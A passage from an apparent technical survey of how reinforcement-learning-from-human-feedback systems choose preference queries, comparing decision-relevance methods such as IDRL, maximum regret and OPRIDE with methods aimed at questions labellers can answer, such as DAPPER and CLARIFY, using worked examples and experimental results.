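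The DPO results don't apply directly to choosing queries for a reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so a good response from another model acts partly as a demonstration. In QPA the label only trains a reward model, and the agent still has to find the behaviour itself. Off-policy pairs may therefore look better in the DPO studies than they would as queries for a separate reward model. The evaluator experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to the reward-model case, and its results weakly favour on-policy data.

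More recent methods still collect labels online but try to explore beyond the behaviour the policy already favours. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that exploration bonuses averaged over the current policy are hard to estimate from few labels, so the policy can stop exploring regions of good behaviour too early. Zhang's method uses past preference data to add a bonus for regions of high uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim questions at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy, however often the policy encounters them. In a simplified setting with a fixed set of options, they prove that the total reward lost while learning over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$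 balances reward against drift from the starting data. With $\beta=1$ the exponent is two thirds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

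## Asking only what could change the choice of policy

Li and Yan's method is one of a family of methods that score a question by its decision relevance, or how much the answer could change the choice of policy. These methods often select the same questions as an on-policy rule, but they can also select questions about behaviour the current policy never produces.

### Three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes. Given the labeller's answers so far, route X is worth between 9 and 10, Y between 8.5 and 11, and Z between 0 and 6. Z's value is the most uncertain, but Z is worth at most 6 and X at least 9, so nothing the labeller says about Z can change the robot's choice. The ranges for X and Y overlap, so the useful question is which of those two the labeller prefers.

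Without another answer, the robot should take Y, which has an expected value of 9.75, compared with 9.5 for X. Suppose a labeller who makes no mistakes compares the two. With probability 0.4 the labeller prefers X, and the robot switches to X, whose expected value rises to 9.58. Otherwise the robot stays with Y, whose expected value rises to 10.22. The average over both answers is 9.97, so the question is worth about 0.22. Learning the exact value of Z is worth nothing, because it would not change the robot's choice.

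Information gain about the reward does not account for this. If we add a fourth route, W, that is worth exactly 3, the labeller is equally likely to prefer Z or W, so comparing them yields one bit of information. Comparing X and Y, where the odds are 60 to 40, yields 0.97 bits. A learner that ranked questions by information gain would ask about Z and W first, even though they are the two worst routes.

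On-policy selection fails differently, because the current policy takes Y and a pool of its recent clips may not contain X at all. QPA's restriction to recent behaviour is an easily computed approximation to decision relevance that excludes Z but can also exclude X. It can also keep behaviour that is irrelevant to the choice. If every route leaves the depot over the same bridge, the bridge appears in every recording, but crossing it adds the same value to each route.

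This approach depends on the ranges being right. If Z is really worth 12, a learner that asks only about X and Y will never correct its estimate of Z. An overconfident reward model is therefore more dangerous under this approach than under a rule that spreads its questions widely.

### Information about differences in return

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four steps to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two paths could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which is two questions instead of four.

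Their method, IDRL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions. The learner draws several reward functions from it and trains a policy for each. This gives a set of candidate policies $\Pi_c$, each roughly optimal under some reward function consistent with the answers so far, so the set would never include route Z.

The learner then looks for the two candidates whose difference in value is most uncertain. Let $\mathbf{f}^{\pi}$ list how often policy $\pi$ visits each state, and let $\mathbf{r}$ list the states' rewards. The expected return is $G(\pi)=\mathbf{f}^{\pi}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, so

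$$G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2)=(\mathbf{f}^{\pi_1}-\mathbf{f}^{\pi_2})\cdot\mathbf{r}.$$

States that both policies visit equally often cancel out, as the bridge does. Writing $D$ for the answers so far, $H$ for entropy and $I$ for information gain, the learner chooses a pair of policies and then a question $q$ with answer $y$:

$$\pi_1,\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c}H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\mid D\big),$$

$$q^*=\arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,(q,y)\mid D\big).$$

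If the learner's belief about the rewards is Gaussian, both steps reduce to comparing variances. The learner finds the pair of policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, then asks the question whose answer would reduce that variance the most.

Lindner and colleagues considered a more direct approach, choosing questions to identify the best policy, and gave two reasons against it. The learner would have to track a distribution over all possible policies, and it would use up questions distinguishing between policies with nearly equal returns.

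In the corridor tasks, a simulated swimmer or four-legged "ant" had to move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated teacher rated 20 clips from a fixed exploratory policy that covered the whole corridor. The table gives the final regret, which is how far the trained policy fell short of the best one.

| Selection rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
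| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. IDRL's questions were first about clips near the starting point and moved along the corridor as the policy learned to travel, while the other rules' questions were spread over the whole corridor. The policies improved even though IDRL's reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

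These tasks suit IDRL well because most of the pool is irrelevant at any given moment. IDRL's advantage over ordinary information gain was small in a simple driving simulator. Lindner and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons each. It learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few tasks, including one with a running cheetah.

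### Regret and the value of an answer

A large uncertainty about a difference matters most if choosing wrongly would be costly. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, build their score on that cost. They describe a path $P$ by a set of features $\phi(P)$ and give it the cost $c(P,w)=\phi(P)\cdot w$, where $w$ holds the labeller's hidden weights. Every plausible weight vector has its own cheapest path. If the learner settles on $P$, but the true weights are $w_Q$ and their cheapest path is $Q$, then the regret is

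$$r(w_P,w_Q)=\frac{c(P,w_Q)}{c(Q,w_Q)}.$$

A regret of 1.2 means that the chosen path costs 20% more than the best one. The learner samples many weight vectors, computes the cheapest path for each, and shows the labeller the two paths that maximise

$$p(w_P)\,p(w_Q)\,\big[r(w_P,w_Q)+r(w_Q,w_P)\big],$$

where $p$ is the current probability of each weight vector. Whichever path the labeller rejects, the answer makes one expensive mistake less likely.

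The formula gives two weight vectors with the same optimal path a regret of 1 in each direction, so a likely pair of this kind can outscore a less likely pair with much higher regret. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would fix this. The paper's driving experiments use a version for rewards that already starts from zero.

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain about the weights, using simulated users. In a driving task with four features, the two did about equally well after ten questions. With more features, information gain left a median error of about 5%, while maximum regret got close to zero by the eighth question. In a navigation task with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. Maximum regret found these paths even though it estimated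 the labeller's weights as badly as information gain did. The pairs it chose were also easier to judge. In the four-feature task, the simulated user had a 94% chance of answering correctly, against 84% under information gain.

Maximum regret looks for one costly mistake. The expected value of information averages over the possible answers instead, as the calculation that gave 0.22 for routes X and Y did. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use it for a robot already at work, which can pause and ask which of two actions a person would prefer. Let $Q(s,a;\omega)$ be the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$ if the person's true task is $\omega$. The robot takes the action with the highest average value, so its prospects given the answers $D$ are

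$$V(D)=\max_a\mathbb{E}_{\omega\mid D}\,Q(s,a;\omega).$$

If a question has two possible answers, with probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, that would extend the data to $D_1$ and $D_2$, its value is

$$P_1V(D_1)+P_2V(D_2)-V(D).$$

The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum separately for each $\omega$ and then averages. Averaged over the possible answers, the result is the same as before the question, so every question would score zero. The version above follows the paper's stated aim of measuring the improvement in the action the robot takes.

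The robot asks the highest-scoring question if that question's value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise carries on without asking. Myers and colleagues compared this method with two other rules in a driving simulator with 22 people. Under one rule, the robot asked when the value of the best action was uncertain, and under the other it asked at random moments. The car's average speed differed from the person's preferred speed by 7.9% with their method, compared with 14.7% for the uncertainty rule and 11.3% for random timing. The robot also asked fewer questions with their method, averaging 8.2, compared with 10.3 and 8.8. Under the uncertainty rule it mostly repeated itself, asking the same question at consecutive steps 8.5 times on average. Under both of the other rules, the robot asked about the two actions with the highest expected value, so the study mainly tests when to ask.

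This score measures the value of only one question at a time. If it would take two answers to change the robot's choice, each question can score zero, and the robot then never asks the first. Planning whole sequences of questions would solve that, but Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that computing the long-term value of reward information is intractable even when the agent only has to choose repeatedly among a fixed set of options.

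### Rewards that amount to the same thing

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best policy unchanged. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that the learner should identify the reward function only up to an equivalence that the designer chooses. The designer supplies a function $f(R,R')$ that is high when two reward functions are alike in the respects that matter. A good question is likely to leave only reward functions that are alike in those respects as plausible candidates.

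Computed directly, this would mean sampling new rewards for every possible answer to every candidate question. Ellis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to reduce the score to

$$\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid w)\,P(q\mid w')\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q\mid w)\big]},$$

where $q$ runs over the possible answers and $P(q\mid w)$ is the probability of that answer if the reward has parameters $w$. Every expectation is over the current belief, so one set of sampled rewards serves for all the candidates. A pair of rewards counts towards an answer to the extent that both of them predict it.

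Suppose four rewards are equally likely, and two favour route X while two favour route Y. Let $f$ be 0 for two rewards that favour the same route and −1 otherwise. One question separates the X rewards from the Y rewards. Another splits each group in half, so either answer leaves one X reward and one Y reward. Either question gives one bit of information about the parameters. The first scores 0, since the remaining rewards agree on the route, and the second scores −0.5, the same as asking nothing.

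The choice of $f$ determines how much the learner tries to find out. Ellis and colleagues tested three versions. The first treats rewards as alike if they predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second treats them as alike if they give similar relative weight to a set of trajectories. The third uses EPIC, an existing measure of distance between reward functions that ignores certain changes known to leave the best policy intact. Ordinary information gain is a special case that treats rewards as alike only if their parameters are identical.

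In three experiments, the learner asked questions in one domain and had to apply the reward in another. Simulated labellers gave the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward.

| Questions about | Reward applied to | Reward model | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic trajectories with 15 random features | Trajectories with 10 of the features distributed differently | Weighted sum of features | 50 |
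| One model of robot arm feeding a patient | A different model of arm | Distance to one of 20 unknown spoon positions | 100 |
| Reddit comments on veterinary advice | Reddit comments on philosophy | Weighted sum of tone, readability and relevance | 50 |

The new scores beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. In the synthetic task, each version did best on the measure it was designed for. With the Reddit comments, the version based on predicted answers ended up ahead on both measures, including the one the trajectory-weight version was designed for. Ellis and colleagues suspect this happened because the questions were chosen one at a time.

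The experiments measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one, but didn't train policies on it. The new scores could use examples from the second domain, which information gain ignored, so some of the improvement may come from knowing where the reward would apply. A version of information gain that weighted its questions towards the second domain would have been a useful comparison.

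### Comparing candidates for the best policy

To find the best policy, a learner can skip scoring and compare two policies that might be best. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PSPL. The learner uses a set of existing comparisons to form an initial belief about the reward and how the environment responds to actions. In each round, it draws two complete hypotheses from that belief, computes the best policy for each, and runs both policies once. The labeller then picks the better trajectory. At the end, the learner returns the best policy for the most probable hypothesis.

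In the example with three routes, each draw favours X with probability 0.4 and Y with probability 0.6. The two draws disagree 48% of the time, so about half of the rounds compare X with Y, the rest compare a route with itself, and none involves Z. IDRL avoids the wasted rounds by searching for the pair with the most uncertain difference, but this search takes more computation.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on simple regret, the shortfall of the final policy, which ignores any losses along the way. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, trajectories of $H$ steps and $K$ new comparisons, the bound grows roughly as

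$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2AH^3}{K}},$$

so four times as many comparisons halve it. More initial data from a competent labeller shrink it further. The proof assumes a finite set of states and a reward that is linear in known features. On two small control problems PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods for learning from preferences. In an image-generation test it reached a higher final reward than one of them, dueling posterior sampling. A program judged the images, and neither rival chose its questions by information gain, so these results don't show that decision relevance was the cause.

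Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, provide a cleaner comparison. Their learner works from a fixed set of recordings. It trains several reward models and a value function $V_i$ for each, which estimates long-run return, then picks the two trajectories that maximise

$$\big|(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1))-(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\big|.$$

OPRIDE gives a question a high score when one value function strongly favours the first trajectory and another strongly favours the second. With ten questions per task, it averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for a method that chose questions by disagreement between reward models.

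OPRIDE also changes how the policy learns from uncertain rewards, so Yang and colleagues varied only the selection rule in a further test on seven tasks. The average scores were 58.1 for random selection, 56.8 for reward disagreement and 83.5 for OPRIDE. About two thirds of OPRIDE's lead over random selection comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, but it had the highest average on every task. The theoretical version of the method first discards policies that cannot be best, but the practical version searches all the recordings, so it could still select questions about a route like Z.

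### The cost of planning for many rewards

Most of these scores require a good policy for each of many candidate rewards, and training even one policy can take hours. In the corridor tasks, IDRL ran for about 40 hours, while the simpler rules took two or three. The neural-network version took about 80 hours, compared with 20, because it trained three extra policies. Computing maximum regret requires the best path for every sampled weight vector. Finding the worst pair exactly is also a hard optimisation problem, so Wilde and colleagues search a limited sample.

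One way to reduce the computation is to plan less often. When Lindner and colleagues updated the candidate policies only once, the running time fell to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant. Regret rose but stayed below that of random selection. Myers and colleagues do the heavy computation in advance by training value functions that take the task $\omega$ as an input, so the robot doesn't need to plan again before each question. OPRIDE uses reward models that share all but their last layer, and estimates that training five such models built on a four-layer network would take about twice as much computation as training one.

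Another reply is to avoid planning for candidate rewards. The score of Ellis and colleagues can compare rewards on a fixed set of trajectories, without finding the best policy for any reward. It needs samples of plausible rewards, and they leave large neural networks to future work. Zhou and Biyik's sampling method might make the score usable with such networks, since it draws these samples with little computation. It would help IDRL less, because IDRL would still have to find a policy for each sampled reward.

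### When the environment changes

A learner that asks only what matters for the present decision leaves the rest of the reward unknown. If a flood closes routes X and Y, the robot has to choose between Z and W, and none of its earlier questions will help. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, and suggest choosing questions for a distribution of environments.

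Wilde and colleagues found that good behaviour in one scenario can predict good behaviour in similar ones. In the driving task, they took many imperfect estimates of a user's weights and moved the other car to new starting positions. The path error in the original scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in the new ones, compared with only 0.28 for the error in the weights. In the navigation task, neither error predicted the path error in new scenarios. The features in that task describe particular areas of the map, so learning about one trip helps little with trips through other areas. The driving test was also mild, because it made only small changes to a single scenario.

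Ellis and colleagues build the new environment into $f$ by comparing rewards on trajectories from the place where the robot will work. The method requires examples from that place but no labels for them. It doesn't help with changes that nobody foresaw.

A learner gains more from ignoring parts of the reward when its future situations are less varied. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small grid worlds, where an expert demonstrated the right action instead of comparing behaviours. When the agent could start from only two squares, choosing demonstrations by a score aimed at the policy's mistakes brought regret to zero within 50 demonstrations, well ahead of choosing them by information gain about the reward. The score weighted each mistake by how often the policy would visit the square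 where it occurred, and without that weighting the advantage disappeared. When the agent could start anywhere, the two methods did about equally well, because almost every part of the reward then mattered to some decision.

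## Asking questions people can answer

A question can bear directly on the choice of policy and still be useless because the labeller can't answer it. In Wilde and colleagues' driving task, maximum-regret questions were easier than information-gain questions, but a high relevance score doesn't guarantee that a question will be easy. In a simulated hammering task in *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the labeller could answer only 13% of the questions chosen for high ensemble disagreement.

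Researchers usually measure query simplicity by the share of questions answered rather than skipped, and by accuracy, the share of those answers that agree with a known reward. Accuracy is easy to compute for a simulated teacher but often impossible to compute for people, because nobody has written down what they really want.

### Four sources of difficulty

The two behaviours a labeller is asked to compare may be nearly equal in value. Suppose a four-legged robot should carry its body 45 cm above the ground. One clip shows it crouching at 29 cm and another shows it standing at 61 cm. The difference is easy to see, but both heights are 16 cm off, so neither clip is the better choice.

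Behaviours can also look alike when their values differ. Two clips of a gripper lifting a glass may look almost the same, even though one grip is loose enough for the glass to slip a second later.

Sometimes labellers have too much to watch or read in the time they are given. Checking two long programs might take an hour, and a labeller who has two minutes will probably judge them by their layout and comments.

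The order of questions matters too. A labeller who has just compared ten clips for how smoothly a robot walks has to work out again what to look for when the next question is about how it holds a cup.

The Bradley–Terry model represents only one source of difficulty, options of near-equal value, because it depends only on the reward gap. A designer could let the labeller-consistency constant vary between questions, but the learner would then have to learn how it varies.

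Preferring easy questions is safest when the hard ones are hard because the options are about equally good. A learner that never asks about two such options and picks the worse one loses little. But if the clips merely look alike, or the answers are too long to check, one option can be much worse than the other, as when one behaviour breaks a glass.

### Why volume removal chooses impossible questions

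Volume removal was a popular selection rule in robotics when Bıyık and colleagues showed that it can give the worst possible question its top score. The learner keeps a set of plausible reward functions, each weighted by its probability. After an answer, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that reward function, so the total weight falls. Volume removal picks the question expected to remove the most weight.

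Let $p_q$ be the probability of answer $q$, averaged over the plausible reward functions. That answer removes $1-p_q$ of the weight, and the learner expects it with probability $p_q$, so the score is

$$\sum_q p_q(1-p_q)=1-\sum_q p_q^2.$$

With $K$ options, the score can't exceed $1-1/K$, and it reaches that value whenever every answer has an average probability of $1/K$. Showing the labeller the same trajectory $K$ times does exactly this. (The printed proof averages the squared probabilities instead of squaring the averages, but the bound holds either way.)

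An example with four equally likely reward functions, each with a weight of 0.25, shows the fault in volume removal. If a question's two options are identical, either answer halves every weight to 0.125. This removes half of the total weight, but when the learner rescales the weights to add up to one, each returns to 0.25, so the answer has changed nothing. If two of the functions instead predict one answer with certainty and the other two predict the opposite, either answer removes half of the total weight by eliminating two functions. Volume removal scores both questions at 0.5, and predictive entropy also scores them equally.

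A question comparing two identical options ties for first place under volume removal, but its information gain is 1 bit minus 1 bit, or zero, which is the lowest possible value.

The robot that asks its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second is a milder case. In that example, the ideal speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 and comparing 2.5 with 7.5 both split this range in half, so volume removal scores them equally. Suppose the reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from the ideal. The rewards for 4.9 and 5.1 then differ by at most 0.2, so the owner picks the better speed at most 55% of the time, and the answer gives about 0.007 bits of information. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 gives about 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

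In practice, volume removal still worked reasonably well. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation. The score has many local peaks, and the search for the best question usually stops at one of them before it finds two identical options. If they are right, a better optimiser would lead volume removal to choose worse questions.

### Simulations and a user study

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and had simulated users answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. Both rules chose from the same 500,000 candidate pairs. Information gain recovered the reward faster on every task. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early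 on, when a mistake can mislead the learner most.

Its questions were only slightly easier than random ones, though. Much of the contrast in these simulations arises because volume removal selects questions that are unusually hard for the labeller to answer.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the car and the tossing robot, and 12 about a real Fetch robot. Each person got 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy it was to choose from 1 to 7 and reported whether they could tell the options apart. After the driving and tossing tasks, they also compared the two behaviours the robot had learned from their answers.

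| Advantage of information gain | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions easier to answer | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Fewer pairs that people couldn't tell apart | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | Not significant |
| Learned behaviour closer to what people wanted | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | Not tested |

The participants had ranked the features by importance before they started, to keep their answers consistent, so they may have found the questions easier than an unprepared labeller would. The study is good evidence against volume removal, but it had no random baseline, so it doesn't establish that people find information-gain questions easier than random ones.

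Bıyık and colleagues accept that their method is only as good as its model of the labeller's choices, and suggest fitting that model to each user. They also define a penalty that favours questions whose options differ mainly in one feature. The penalty is a constant minus the gap between the largest and second-largest feature differences. If two options differ by 0.8 in speed and 0.1 in height, the penalty falls by 0.7. If they differ by 0.7 in height instead, it falls by only 0.1. They used the penalty to test a rule for when to stop asking, and did not measure whether it made the questions easier for people.

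### Learning which pairs people can decide

A learner can also tell which questions are hard from the ones labellers give up on. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) does this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and starts by measuring how often people can't decide.

They describe each behaviour by a few features $f_k$, such as body height and tilt, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and compare them with a target $f^*_k$. With $n$ features, the error of a trajectory $\tau$ is

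$$d(\tau)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|f_k(\tau)-f^*_k\big|,$$

and the discriminability of a pair is the difference between its two errors. The robots at 29 and 61 cm both have an error of 0.28, so their discriminability is zero although they look nothing alike. A level robot at the target height and a level one 8 cm lower have a discriminability of 0.14. If the other robot is instead 16 cm too high and tilted by four degrees, the figure is 0.42.

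Five people judged 105 pairs of videos. A reference video above each pair showed the target posture, and the participants could answer "left", "right" or "can't decide". At the lowest levels of discriminability, they answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. That share fell as discriminability rose, and above 0.4 they always chose a video. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level, and always right above 0.3.

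The participants seem to have recognised fairly well when they didn't know the answer. If they had been made to guess on the 60% they left undecided, accuracy on the least distinct pairs would have dropped from about 80% to about 62%. But the sample is tiny, and the participants were matching a picture, not stating their own preference. They could also weigh height against tilt as they liked, while the formula weights the two equally, so some of the "wrong" answers may only reflect different priorities.

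DAPPER trains a second network, the discriminator, on the record of decided and undecided questions. The network takes two trajectories and estimates the probability that a person could choose between them, and the order of the two makes no difference. The full method runs in a loop:

1. Train a new policy from scratch. Its reward is 40% the learned preference reward and 60% the average discriminability between its behaviour and that of earlier policies.
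2. Compare the new policy with earlier ones in ten questions, with more weight on pairs that the discriminator rates as decidable.
3. Retrain the reward model on the decided answers, and the discriminator on all of them.

Training from scratch is meant to address a weakness of on-policy questions. Successive versions of one policy behave alike, and clips from a single version are even more similar. As a policy improves, its behaviours become closer in value, so the labeller more often has to give up on choosing between them. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore include only one behaviour from the current policy in each pair.

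In their main experiments, Kadokawa and colleagues replaced people with a program that declined every pair whose discriminability was below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. DAPPER needed the fewest questions at all three thresholds, and they estimated that it needed about 90% fewer than earlier methods. At 0.4, methods that drew both clips from one policy failed to learn the target posture within 2,000 questions. A version of DAPPER without the discriminability reward needed more than three times as many questions as the full method. When the threshold was far above the human range, DAPPER also failed, because it could find hardly any pairs that the program would answer.

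Some of this gain must come from the greater variety of behaviour rather than from easier questions, because DAPPER still beat the single-policy baseline when the program answered every question. Creating the pairs also seems to matter much more than choosing among them. The chance of picking an earlier policy is proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate, and the best setting was $\alpha=0.001$. As $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the formula as printed makes the most decidable pair just 0.1% more likely than the least decidable one, which is close to random selection. Larger values of $\alpha$ produced more answerable questions but slower learning, because the same easy comparisons kept coming up.

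### Teachers who skip unclear questions

CLARIFY is a method for learners that have only a fixed set of recordings and so cannot create new behaviour. Mu and colleagues tested it with a simulated teacher that skips a pair of segments if their total rewards differ by less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the average segment's reward. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and an average of 100 per segment, the teacher skips any pair less than 50 apart, and the reward model learns nothing from the skipped pairs.

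The method trains an encoder, a network that maps each segment to a point in a 16-dimensional space. One part of the training moves two segments apart if the teacher could choose between them and together if the teacher skipped. Another part takes two pairs the teacher decided and moves the two winners closer together, and the two losers closer together, relative to the distance between winners and losers. Because this part uses pairs of answers, a thousand answers give it about half a million examples. Segments of similar quality end up near each other.

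To find questions simple enough for people to answer, the learner checks how often they answered earlier pairs at each distance. It samples candidates mostly from the distances where people answered more pairs than they skipped, then chooses among those candidates by ensemble disagreement, a measure of uncertainty.

The table shows results with $\epsilon=0.5$. OPRL ranks by disagreement alone, and MR uses the same kind of reward model without that ranking. The scores are success rates in per cent, except for walking, which is scored by total reward.

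| Task | Answerable: MR | Answerable: OPRL | Answerable: CLARIFY | Score: MR | Score: OPRL | Score: CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 47% | 32% | 76% | 14 | 57 | 78 |
| Hammer a nail | 50% | 13% | 63% | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Sweep into a target | 37% | 26% | 69% | 23 | 61 | 68 |
| Walker, walk | 36% | 16% | 47% | 323 | 646 | 796 |

Ranking by disagreement favoured pairs that the teacher would skip. CLARIFY's share of answerable questions was roughly two to three times OPRL's, and almost five times on hammering. CLARIFY had the highest average score on all nine of the study's tasks at this setting, and on eight when the teacher skipped more questions ($\epsilon=0.7$).

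OPRL also scored higher than MR on all nine tasks, although it got fewer answers on the four where Mu and colleagues counted them. A few answers about disputed pairs apparently helped more than many answers about pairs that were merely clear. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because in a separate test of label budgets, the paper gives MR the same average scores on two tasks that it gives OPRL in the main comparison. CLARIFY also did worse when it chose only the clearest pairs, scoring 61 on the dial and 49 on sweeping, against 78 and 68 for the full method. On sweeping, this variant did worse than OPRL, even though the teacher skipped three quarters of OPRL's questions. Mu and colleagues suspect that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another.

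CLARIFY's designers also tested it with themselves as the labellers. In the walking task, with 100 questions per run and three runs for each method, they could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's, compared with 47% and 16% for the simulated teacher. The difference in their accuracy was larger than the difference in how many questions they could answer, with 87% of their labels for CLARIFY agreeing with the true reward and 67% of those for OPRL. They evidently attempted many pairs that the simulated teacher would have skipped, and often got them wrong. The policies reached total rewards of 421 for CLARIFY and 266 for OPRL. Labellers who designed one of the methods are not ideal judges of it, and three runs are few, but judging by the accuracy figures, wrong answers may sometimes be a bigger problem than skipped ones.

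### Clips that look alike

Reward gaps don't help with pairs that are hard to judge by eye. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) choose robot-arm clips by how the arm moves. They point out that an uncertainty rule may pick a clip in which the arm barely moves, which gives the reward model little information and is easy to mislabel. Their rule first estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster within each clip and keeps the pairs with the most spread-out motion. It then finds the main axis of movement in each remaining clip and gives priority to pairs whose axes $v_0$ and $v_1$ have a low cosine similarity $v_0\cdot v_1$.

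The standard calculation may return either of two opposite directions, because both describe the same axis. Two clips with the same motion can therefore get a similarity of −1 and be treated as the most distinct pair. Using the arm's net displacement would avoid this. The rule would also work poorly for tasks where the skill is holding still, such as keeping a full cup level.

On six simulated tasks, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%, and adding it to another method, MRN, raised it from 54% to 97%. These gains reflect both SENIOR's rule for selecting clips and a new exploration bonus, which sends the robot towards rarely visited states that resemble those in the labelled clips. They don't show whether the selected clips are easier for people to compare, because the teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward. Similar clips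 don't confuse such a program, so clearer ones cannot have improved its answers. Any gain from the selection rule must have come from choosing clips that were more informative about the task.

### The order of the questions

Uncertainty rules tend to jump between dissimilar questions, because an answer lowers the uncertainty around the question just asked and the highest remaining score often belongs to a quite different one. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that this can slow the teacher down or raise the error rate, which would offset some of the effort active learning is supposed to save.

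Racca and colleagues had 26 people teach NAO, a small humanoid robot, under three strategies. One picked the questions with the highest uncertainty, another took account of the flow of the questions to keep the teacher's workload low, and the third was a hybrid. They judged the hybrid a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work the teachers felt they were doing. Racca's doctoral thesis, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), reports that the choice of strategy affected the teachers' error rates and response times as well as their workload.

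A response model that treats each question separately cannot represent this effect. A learner that asks one teacher one question at a time has to give up some information to stay on one subject. Most RLHF systems, however, collect answers in batches and update the reward model only when a batch is complete. They could choose the questions by any criterion and then put related ones next to each other without losing information.

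### Difficult pairs for language models

Most of the evidence on simplicity comes from robotics, where clips last a few seconds. The problem should be worse for language models, whose answers take minutes to read and sometimes require expert knowledge to check. The clearest available result for language models concerns pairs that are difficult for a model rather than for a person. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) sorts preference pairs by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the label of a pair it has not trained on. Across four models and UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, training on the most difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

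Difficulty here means difficulty for the model, and a person might find the same pairs easy. With the usual logistic loss, a model that scores two responses equally has a loss of 0.69. A higher loss means that the model gives a higher score to the response the labeller rejected. This may happen because the label is wrong, the better response has merits that a small model can't detect, or the model has learned something false that the label would correct. Only the wrong labels are clearly worth dropping. An AI model supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, so the result is not evidence about human effort or reliability.

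Disagreement between labellers has a similar ambiguity. If half of a group prefers each response, everyone may be unsure, or half may firmly want brief answers while the other half firmly wants detailed ones. A single reward function represents both cases as a 50% chance of preferring either response. Filtering out contested pairs removes some noise in the first case, but in the second it hides a real conflict about what the model should do. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two cases, since people who are unsure will often change their answers and people with firm views mostly won't.

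### What easy questions leave out

Some questions seem easy because the labeller judges the wrong thing. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people give too little weight to factual errors in their overall preference scores. Labellers also reported fewer factual errors when the responses were made more assertive. The study found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

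When a medical question has one confident, wrong answer and one cautious, correct answer, a labeller who isn't a doctor may quickly pick the confident one without feeling any doubt. A discriminator trained on "can't decide" answers, a filter for fast answers and a filter for agreement between labellers would all rate this pair as easy and keep it with the wrong label. They would also screen out a pair over which a more careful labeller hesitated.

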